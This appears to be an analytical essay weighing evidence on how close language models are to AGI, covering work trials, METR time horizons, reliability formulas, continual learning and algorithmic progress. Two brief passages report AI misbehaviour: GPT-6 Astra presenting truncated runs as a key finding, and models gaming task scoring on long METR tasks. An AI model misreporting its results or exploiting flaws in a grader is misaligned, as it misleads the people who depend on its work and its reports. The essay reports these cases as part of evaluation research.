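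The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI explains that the index, like a chess rating, has no maximum. A score therefore can't be read as a percentage of the way to AGI. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the index.

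An earlier round, published in October, shows in detail how such attempts fail. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without human help.

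*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected all of their work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. A fairly high average can still produce few usable results because a few faults are enough to make a piece of work unusable. For example, if a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. To do so half the time, it would need a 93% chance on each. Real errors aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

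The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. In research design, they could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. This mistake is harder to spot than a cluttered chart, because readers would have to check the experiment's settings to discover that the finding was false.

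The failures had been cruder in February, when Anson Ho tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but its predictions were often far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article that left out the graphs and some of the survey questions it was supposed to cover. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds, but the revisions introduced new problems while fixing some of the old ones, and he decided it would be easier to rewrite the article himself. The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website. One agent had trouble copying and pasting, and another copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

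By November the errors had become subtler. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick called the new model "almost" AGI and wrote that its unevenness had become harder to describe and was no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. This is progress, but subtle errors can take an expert longer to find.

Epoch's results come from a small organisation and a handful of tasks, and the test understates progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score could stay at 65% while models do more of the work.

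### Code that a maintainer would merge

Most coding benchmarks check whether a program works. The maintainer of a shared software project must also consider whether a change is tidy, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a maintainer would merge an AI's change into the project. The researchers work for Cognition, which sells coding agents.

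Cognition released the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, and Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%, in Anthropic's comparison the following month. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an earlier version, in which an agent receives a copy of an open-source project and one reported problem, then works alone on a fix. Grading combines tests the agent can't see with a maintainer's list of requirements.

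Models had reached 97% on an older coding benchmark by July. The new test uses hard problems, so its 49.1% result doesn't mean that maintainers would reject half of a model's ordinary changes. But language models should have their greatest advantage in programming, which has plenty of human examples and automatic checks for RLVR. A program can easily check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a maintainer will find it easy to maintain. Epoch's reviewers concluded that they had too little information to judge whether version 1.1 is a sound benchmark.

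### Easier standards and higher scores

Models do much better in some other studies of professional work. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment, that experts wrote to represent 44 occupations. Mercor's APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and corporate law. MIT researchers asked workers to judge AI's answers to tasks from a US government database of occupations and collected more than 60,000 evaluations, according to MIT Sloan.

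| Trial | Source of tasks | Judge | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects | Human evaluators | At least as good as the freelancer's work | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Epoch's October trial | Epoch's regular work | Epoch | All requirements for an employee's work | No model met it reliably; the best averaged 65% of requirements |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Open-source software | Tests and maintainers' criteria | Good enough to merge | 49.1% (November 2026) |
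| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations | Human experts | At least as good as a professional's work | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | An AI model with a list of correct facts | Agreement with the list | 30% (February 2026) |
| MIT study | Government database of work tasks | Workers in the field | Minimally sufficient without edits | About 50–75% across models |

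In February, the top score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both compare a model's work with a professional's, so a difference in standards can't explain the gap. But their tasks differ. GDPval's tasks take about seven hours, come with all the necessary information, and usually call for documents or spreadsheets rather than animation.

The MIT study shows more directly how results depend on the quality required. In late 2025, models scored a 7 on roughly 65% of tasks, but their chance of scoring a 9, the mark for superior work, never exceeded 50%, according to Fortune (2026). Premise 1 is therefore well supported if covering a task means producing acceptable writing from a clear brief. The evidence is much weaker for work that has to be ready to use and involves design, judgement or research.

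### Whether slow adoption reveals missing ability

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dismissed as "cope" the common explanation that AI has replaced so few workers because firms need time to adopt any new technology, including time to change procedures, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. He argued that an AI with the abilities of a human worker would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies could share what they learned. It would also be less risky to hire, because an employer who had tested one copy would know what to expect from the next. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel thought firms would spend trillions on such a system if it existed.

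Patel quoted Byrnes, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy almost immediately, and that an AGI could do so in the same way. Patel thought that models mainly lacked the ability to pick up the skills particular to one workplace. He described a dinner at which a biologist explained that part of her job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this would be easy to train for. Patel argued that a laboratory can't build a new training process for every small task like this, and that human employees can do such tasks without one.

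This is a strong argument against the claim that AGI already exists and firms have simply been slow to notice. But it is weak evidence of how far language models still have to go, because a system could lack only one important ability and still be unable to replace anyone. The two explanations also overlap. If a model does two thirds of a task well, a firm has to work out who will check the result and finish the rest, and that reorganisation takes time. A system that did the whole job would require much less reorganisation.

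Several kinds of data could help separate the explanations. If firms kept finding new uses for a model that hadn't changed, they would be at least partly responsible for the delay. If use jumped whenever a better model appeared, the models' limited ability was probably the obstacle. New companies with no old procedures to change would be another good test, especially if they still hired people for work that models supposedly do well. Researchers could also measure how quickly employers hand over tasks that models can do to a professional standard. Epoch's chart-making is one such task, and it was partly automated within months, but Epoch is a small organisation that studies AI.

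The trials on real work favour Patel's explanation, since office politics can't explain why a model fails when it has a workspace, a clear task and willing judges. But the trials also show models quickly gaining the ability they lacked. Patel wrote that models were becoming more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. The success rate on the Remote Labor Index then rose more than sixteenfold in about a year.

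Evidence from workplaces is more ambiguous. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI more than doubled and that OpenAI's spending on coding agents for its own staff rose sharply. Better models and growing familiarity could both have caused this. In Epoch AI's survey of workers, AI saved time on 37% of tasks when it helped with part of the work, and on 53% when it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, which suggests that some of the problem is the output rather than employers' reluctance. The Center for AI Safety cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, though companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

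Price is a third possible obstacle. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) notes that many tasks aren't worth the cost of Fable 5.2. The model costs $40 per million output tokens (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026), so the $600 fee for an average freelance project would buy 15 million tokens, ignoring the cost of input. That is probably enough for one project, but the price could matter a lot for routine tasks worth a few cents each.

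### A share of tasks is not a share of a job

All these percentages count tasks, but a job is more than a collection of tasks with clear instructions. A freelance brief contains most of what the client wants, while an employee often has to work that out through conversation. The trials also leave out most of a company's history, policies and conflicting priorities. Even a 60-hour project is short compared with a job that someone learns over several years. Brand and Burnham therefore think that if models scored very high, people would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do, but whole professions would not disappear.

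If a model took over tasks that fill 80% of someone's week, and checking its work took no time, that person could do at most five times as much work. The employer would still need someone for the remaining fifth. The remaining work can also change. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, where staff prepare questions in advance. If an AI could write better questions, the harder part would be understanding the answers and asking good follow-ups during the recording. He warns that people who equate a job with a few tasks and predict when AI will do those tasks will expect automation too soon.

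The restrictions can also make models look worse than they would be in practice. A freelancer can ask the client a question or correct a draft after a complaint, but the agents in these trials get one attempt. A few minutes of human feedback might fix some of their failures. If so, the agents would be useful assistants sooner, but they would not meet a definition of AGI that requires them to work as independently as a capable adult.

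Trials like these measure how far language models are from general intelligence better than exams do, but they are no more useful than the test batteries for predicting when a brain-derived algorithm could arrive. They also don't test whether a language model could master an unfamiliar job over several months without retraining. Success at that would be the most direct evidence against Byrnes's view.

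## Whether the last gaps are the hardest to close

The second premise of the head-start argument is that incremental work will close the remaining gaps. A common doubt is that the last few gaps will take the longest, either because models do something only most of the time or because they lack an ability altogether. Unreliability would probably delay any new kind of system, including one built on a brain-derived algorithm, so it affects when AGI arrives more than which approach reaches it first. A missing ability, however, could stop language models but not a competing approach, which could then overtake them.

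### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known measure of reliability on longer work comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed at each one. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to human working time. The model's 50% length, which METR calls its time horizon, is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour length can do half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and usually does them several times faster than a person.

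The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown very quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4 at under 4 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour and Claude Opus 4.5 at just over five hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By May 2026 the best models had exceeded the test's range, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and people had been timed on just five of those.

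In November, researchers at METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

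The measured doubling time depends on the start date. METR's earlier figures were 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* argued that the fastest pace would probably not last beyond 2026 or 2027, because it came from a rapid rise in spending on reinforcement learning, which would soon make up a large part of the computing budget. The latest figure, about 110 days, could reflect that slowdown or just a change in the tasks.

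The trend in task lengths is more reliable than the lengths themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every length wrong by a factor of 2.3. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

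### From half the time to 99% of the time

Few employers would hand over work that comes back wrong half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out how much shorter a task must be for a model to do it dependably. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, and that one failure ruins the whole task. If the chance of getting through a minute is r, the chance of getting through T minutes is r^T. Let H be the 50% length, so that r^H is one half. Then:

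P(success) = 2^(−T/H)

H works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. A model that succeeds half the time on a week's work should succeed a quarter of the time on two weeks' work. Setting the probability to p and solving for T gives the longest task that the model can do with that reliability:

T = H × ln p ÷ ln 0.5

The formula gives a task length of 0.32 H for 80% reliability and 0.0145 H for 99%, about one sixty-ninth of the 50% length. The table applies the formula to a model with a 50% length of 40 hours and shows how long each reliability level would take to reach 40-hour tasks if every length kept doubling every 3.6 months.

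| Reliability | Length of task today | Doublings needed to reach 40 hours | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 1.6 | 6 |
| 90% | 6 hours | 2.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 6.1 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 9.4 | 34 |

Each additional nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) cuts the length of task a model can complete by a factor of about ten, and recovering that length takes about 3.3 more doublings. That is a year at the present pace, or two years at the pace Ord used in 2025, which was one doubling every seven months. These delays are substantial, but none would keep language models from AGI for decades.

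The same assumption makes long tasks look very expensive. If a failed attempt means starting again, a task of length T takes a model 2^(T/H) attempts on average, which is two for a task of length H and 32 for one five times as long. A forum post, *Agent economics*, concludes that falling prices can hardly help and that only a longer half-life will. It argues that this requires a breakthrough in continual learning, which is doubtful because the 50% length has doubled about nine times since GPT-4 without one. The cost also falls sharply if someone can check the work along the way. If the longer task is checked after each fifth, the model needs about two attempts at each part, or ten short attempts in total instead of 32 long ones.

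### How well the formula fits

Ord found that his curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's, although his has one adjustable number for each model and METR's has two. His curve also explained why the 50% and 80% lengths had doubled at almost exactly the same rate, since halving the chance of failure per minute doubles both. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% length was 15 minutes and the 50% length was 59 minutes. The ratio between them was 0.25, compared with 0.32 from Ord's formula.

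He gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis in which the chance of failure can change during a task:

P(success) = 2^(−(T/H)^k)

This is the old formula when k is 1. If k is lower, the risk of failure is highest at the start of a task and falls as the task goes on. The estimate of k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and hardly changed as the models improved. With k at 0.6, a model does better than the old formula predicts on very long tasks and worse on short ones. The task length it can complete 99% of the time falls to about 0.0009 H, which is two minutes for our 40-hour model. Raising that to 40 hours would take ten doublings, or about three years.

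METR's curve fits slightly better still, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% length about 20 times longer than the revised formula. That would bring the wait back to around two years. The curves agree closely in the middle, where nearly all the data are, but disagree about rare failures. Ord calls the 99% lengths "deeply uncertain". METR declines to publish any because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

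Experiments that vary the number of steps have not settled how the risk of failure at each step changes over a long task. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. A constant failure rate fit the results better than two other simple descriptions in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But within long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, so the risk rose, whereas Ord's revised formula has it falling. DeepSeek-V3, for example, always succeeded at following a hidden chain of four links, but managed eight links 67% of the time and sixteen only 27%. A constant failure rate that gave 67% on eight links would give 45% on sixteen. The models were old and mostly small by the standards of late 2026.

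*Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers ten models and 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then stayed about level at 52.1% on very long ones. One model, Qwen3 30B, did worse on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. The average did better than predicted, since at a constant rate 76.3% on a short task would imply about 34% on one four times as long. But averages are a poor test of the constant-rate formula, because the strong models keep succeeding at lengths where the weak ones have already failed.

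METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the length at which its success rate was then 50%. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed six times in a row on only one task in 64. Much of what looks like unreliability is therefore a fixed inability to do certain tasks. An employer who learned which tasks GPT-5 reliably completes could assign it only those and get a success rate far above 50%, but would gain nothing from having it retry tasks it always fails.

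Some doublings may also be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid growth of 2024 and early 2025 probably came from models moving through this range, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Models have kept improving quickly on tasks beyond 30 minutes, which is better evidence for the head-start argument than the earlier growth.

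### How much reliability AGI requires

An AGI has to match a capable adult, and adults fail at long tasks too. The people METR hired succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, by Ord's reading of its graph, and a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. They were new to each task and worked under time pressure, so professionals in their own jobs would do much better. Still, a system shouldn't need 99% success on week-long tasks to count as AGI.

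People's success rates fall more slowly than models' as tasks get longer. Their k is about 0.37, so if a person and a model had the same 50% length, the person would be more likely than the model to succeed on a task ten times as long. Ord suggested in 2025 that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. But he noted that the difference could also arise because the human graph combines people of different ability, which flattens the curve even if each person fails at a constant rate.

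A larger worry is that the test tasks are too tidy, since they come with complete instructions and a program that checks the answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's trend. At 80% success, the models handled real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The trend-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

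If real work improved at the same rate as the test scores, a 33-fold gap would take five doublings to close, or 18 months. Naam expects it to take much longer, because OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend would predict, but four months at one company is too short to establish that. The trend-based figures are also converted from Epoch's index rather than measured directly, and an 80% standard is harsh if some requests are impossible. If 15% of the tasks employees set were impossible as written, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80%. Even with generous allowances for these problems, the gap is too large for the 40-hour figure to be read as a week of ordinary office work.

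### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a well-known example of a technology that seemed almost finished for decades. In 1995 a van from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of the 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while its makers worked the pedals. In 2005 five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert race, a year after the best entrant had managed seven miles. Google began its project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have access to the technology within five years. The project, which later became Waymo, opened a ride service with no one at the wheel to the general public in 2020, but only in part of Phoenix.

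Waymo's driverless taxi service now works well where it operates. The company reported in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By its own analysis of 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence, since American drivers would cause fewer than two in that many miles. The service is still limited to certain cities, and remote staff advise the cars in situations the software has trouble handling.

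Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, drew a general lesson from this on Patel's podcast in October 2025. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. Around 2014, he had taken a faultless ride in one of Google's cars and concluded that the product was close.

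Under Karpathy's rule, the last nine is no harder than the others. But finishing takes much longer than a demonstration suggests, because a spectator can't tell a car that fails once in a hundred trips from one that fails once in a million. Ord's formula also implies that each nine takes equally long, if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles at a steady rate. Tesla needed about two years for each nine, while language models would need about one at their present pace.

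Several causes of the delay in self-driving cars have no close counterpart in most office work. A car's mistake can kill someone within a second, and nobody can review the decision first or undo it afterwards. Regulators therefore demand evidence of safety in advance, which companies have to gather on public roads. Each new city also requires vehicles, depots and local testing. In an office, someone can review a draft contract or a piece of code before it is used. Partial success is also more useful there. A programming assistant that is right 90% of the time saves work, but a taxi with the same success rate still needs a driver to carry passengers. The assistant's developer can earn money and collect examples of its failures years before it is dependable.

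Employees, like driverless cars, face many unusual situations. A car must cope with fallen trees and policemen waving it the wrong way, and an employee must deal with clients who contradict themselves. Checking a model's work also offers less protection than it first appears to. Mistakes like GPT-6 Astra's false finding in Epoch's experiment take a lot of effort to catch, and a reader who must verify everything may save no time. Karpathy thinks programming resembles driving because one error can do serious harm, such as exposing the private data of millions of people. Medicine and law, like driving, have their own regulators.

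The history of self-driving cars is a reason to add years to a forecast based on impressive demonstrations, but it is weaker evidence that language models will never reach general intelligence. Engineers did close the gap between demonstrations and reliable driving, and they did so with the broad approach they had already been pursuing, adding deep learning along the way. A brain-derived system would have to make the same progress from demonstration to reliable use before anyone trusted it to drive a car or run a payroll, unless it learned from its mistakes so quickly that the last gaps were no longer the hardest to close.

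### Learning on the job

Continual learning is the leading candidate for an ability that language models lack altogether. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage was a sign of this. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so what it learns during a task exists only in its context window, the text it can take in at once, and is lost afterwards unless the harness saves notes. A person's brain changes throughout the working day. After six months, a good employee knows from memory which figures the finance director will question, and judges new cases better without being able to say exactly why.

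Patel argued in December 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a basic problem. Developers were paying companies to build practice environments that taught models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. If models would soon learn such things for themselves at work, he reasoned, the expense was pointless, and if they wouldn't, AGI was not close. He expected a first version of continual learning within a year, but thought that matching how people learn might take another five to ten years. He has since shortened his forecasts. In an earlier essay he had compared models' use of notes to teaching the saxophone by having each pupil play once, fail and write instructions for the next. No instructions would enable a beginner to play well at the first attempt.

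Byrnes went further in a 2026 essay, arguing that imitation can't produce a continual learner even in principle. A program might learn a video game by trial and error, adjusting its weights after each of millions of moves. A language model trained to imitate that program at every stage of its progress would have to predict how it will play after a million adjustments. To do that, the model would have to work out the effect of all those adjustments using only its own fixed weights and context window. Byrnes says the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will have learned is to run it, but then the algorithm is doing the learning and the imitator is redundant. People are continual learners too, so a model trained to imitate what they write acquires the results of their learning but not the process.

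The argument is persuasive about what frozen weights can do over very long periods. It applies much less to language models in the broad sense, because their developers already have an algorithm that changes weights and can run it again on a model's experience at work. Byrnes would reply that existing methods learn too poorly from experience for this to help much. That may be true, but it is a claim about how well retraining works and needs experimental evidence.

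The optimistic reply is that a model with enough substitutes can do without human-style learning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued similarly to Patel in February 2026 that broad training and long contexts might be enough. Suppose an office worker reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day, or about 27,000 tokens. The K2 Team's model, which has a context window of 512,000 tokens, could hold 19 working days of that. A year would take about six million tokens. Context windows could grow that large, and summaries let a model retain information from more text than its window can hold. Such summaries helped GPT-6 Astra reach a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

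Those games last minutes, though, and fitting a record into the context window doesn't ensure that a model draws the right lessons from it. Summaries are risky because someone has to decide in advance what will matter. In Mittal's experiments, models that worked from a shortened history deteriorated faster than models that saw everything. Stored notes work well for facts and procedures, such as a client's address or the steps for closing the monthly accounts, but less well for the kind of judgement that Patel's saxophone example illustrates.

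### Models that update during use

Researchers have begun to test the remaining substitute, changing the weights as the model works. In June 2025 Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT described SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage, writes its own study notes and trains on them. Asked questions about the passage without seeing it again, the model answered 32.7% correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. After reinforcement learning had taught it which kinds of notes helped, it answered 47% correctly. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the early ones.

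This is the old problem of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta reduced it by giving a model a large bank of memory slots and updating only the few slots most relevant to each new fact. Ordinary training on the new facts cut the model's score on older general-knowledge questions by 89%, while their method cut it by 11% and taught the model just as much. Both experiments used small models and simple facts, so they don't show whether the same methods can store a skill.

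Two other experiments changed the weights for a single use. Arnuv Tandon and colleagues (December 2025) built a model that compresses a long text into its weights by training on it as it reads. At 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast as an ordinary transformer and predicted the text about as well, but it was much worse at recalling a particular detail. In January 2026 Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an openly available model on one hard problem at a time. For a few hundred dollars a problem, it wrote code for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier entries in a competition. The updates were meant to produce one excellent solution, not to make the model better at anything else.

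These results make it hard to argue that language models can't learn from experience at all. They can store new facts without forgetting most of what they knew, and improve at a problem that has a reliable score. An employee does both at once for years, with vague and delayed feedback, and applies the lessons from one kind of task to another. Nobody has shown a language model doing that. A central question in the dispute between Byrnes and his critics is whether closing this gap takes scale and engineering or a different learning rule.

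### Leftover gaps and concentrated effort

Easy gaps tend to close first, so those that remain tend to be hard, even if no single gap has become harder. Suppose a technology has 100 shortcomings. Half are easy, with a 50% chance of being fixed in any year, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. In the first year, engineers can expect to fix 30% of the total. After three years, about 43 are left, 36 of them hard, and engineers can expect to fix only 16% of those 43 in the following year. A forecast based on the first year's rate would therefore be much too high.

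But engineers don't keep working on problems they have solved. If they spread the original effort over the 43 that remain, each gets 2.3 times as much attention. If the chance of a fix rises in proportion, the yearly rate goes up to about 37%, faster than at the start. If it rises only with the square root of effort, the rate is about 24%, and progress still slows. Focusing effort on fewer problems therefore makes up for their greater difficulty when extra effort brings nearly proportional progress, but not when returns diminish quickly or nobody knows what to try.

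Language models have improved most where failures are easy to score, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works there. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to expose a deep weakness, and the leading models mastered it within nine months. Visual errors are probably easy to score too, since a program can generate unlimited pictures with known contents. Reliability on well-defined tasks should also improve with effort, as the steady doubling in the length of tasks that models can complete suggests.

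Progress is less predictable on work that calls for judgement. For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR staff graded the results. According to Faisal, they found none good enough to use. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the standard for designing evaluations, and Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar". This is progress on a problem that has no automatic score, but there are too few tasks of this kind to tell how fast it will continue.

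Continual learning lies between these cases. Companies have a strong reason to work on it, since an assistant that learned its employer's business would be worth far more than one that needed the same explanations every day. Researchers can already measure progress on parts of the problem, such as remembering facts without forgetting others. But the most important part is whether a model becomes good at an unfamiliar job over several months, and each test of that takes several months. Such slow feedback would make concentrated effort less effective even if the solution turned out to be a modest addition to existing language models.

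## Experiments and measurements on how learning algorithms improve

How soon language models reach AGI depends partly on how quickly developers improve the algorithms behind them. Past improvements also suggest whether researchers would recognise a superior brain-derived algorithm in a small experiment, and how much more work they would have to do before it beat language models.

### Compute-equivalent gain

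If an old training method needs 3 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a certain accuracy at predicting text and a new one needs 10²⁰, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 3, because it helps as much as tripling the computation would. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as a function f(C), where C is the number of operations the old method uses and C/f(C) is the number the new method needs for the same result. If f is 3 at every scale, one small experiment is enough to measure it. If f rises from 3 for small models to 100 for large ones, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a small experiment will greatly underestimate the gain for large models.

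*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of past gains. It analyzed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period this comes to a 22,000-fold gain. But computing budgets also grew about fourfold a year, so it is hard to tell from such data whether researchers kept finding new ideas or a few old ideas worked better on bigger computers.

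### What produced the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains had predicted a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Including published estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better data, raised the total to a factor of about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

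They then trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to each family:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The loss is the average penalty for mispredicting the next token, C is the number of operations, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer made better use of each increase in computation. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to get within 3.4 of the minimum loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. At the scale of leading models in 2017, the gap was about 77-fold. The two exponents imply that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles whenever the LSTM's computation grows tenfold. Undoing the transformer's later refinements lowered its exponent only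 slightly, to 0.089.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide computation between a larger network and more text. Influential advice from 2020 was to favour larger networks. In 2022 researchers found that network size and the amount of text should grow together. This correction matters little for small models but saves a lot of computation on large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2023 budgets and attributed a 352-fold gain to the transformer, 3.7-fold to the corrected balance and 2.6-fold to everything else they counted. Together these multiply to about 3,360. The first two account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add. The total is a factor of 6.5 short of 22,000, a gap that better data or many small innovations could explain.

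The 2023 estimate extrapolates across a factor of about 65,000 in computation. Training a 29-million-weight network on 40 tokens per weight, as in the experiment, takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, while the budget for 2023 was 1.3 × 10²². Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The experiment is good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but weak evidence of how big it had become by 2023.

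Scale-dependence also makes annual rates of progress hard to interpret. If developers invented nothing for several years and simply trained the same kind of transformer on ever larger computers, their algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. A rapid historical trend therefore does not guarantee that researchers are still finding better algorithms.

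### Whether a better algorithm would look better in a small experiment

A new algorithm can look worse than the old one at small scale and be far better at large scale. Suppose its scaling exponent is 0.12, compared with the transformer's 0.093, and the two perform equally well at 10¹⁸ operations. In a test at 10¹⁶ operations, it would need almost three times as much computation to match the transformer's performance. Most researchers would probably drop it, even though at 10²⁵ operations it would need only about 1/38 as much computation as the transformer.

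Something similar may have happened with reasoning models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that reasoning training would have done little for a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a likely reason, which is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce and a weak model rarely succeeds. Small experiments can also mislead in the other direction. An OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

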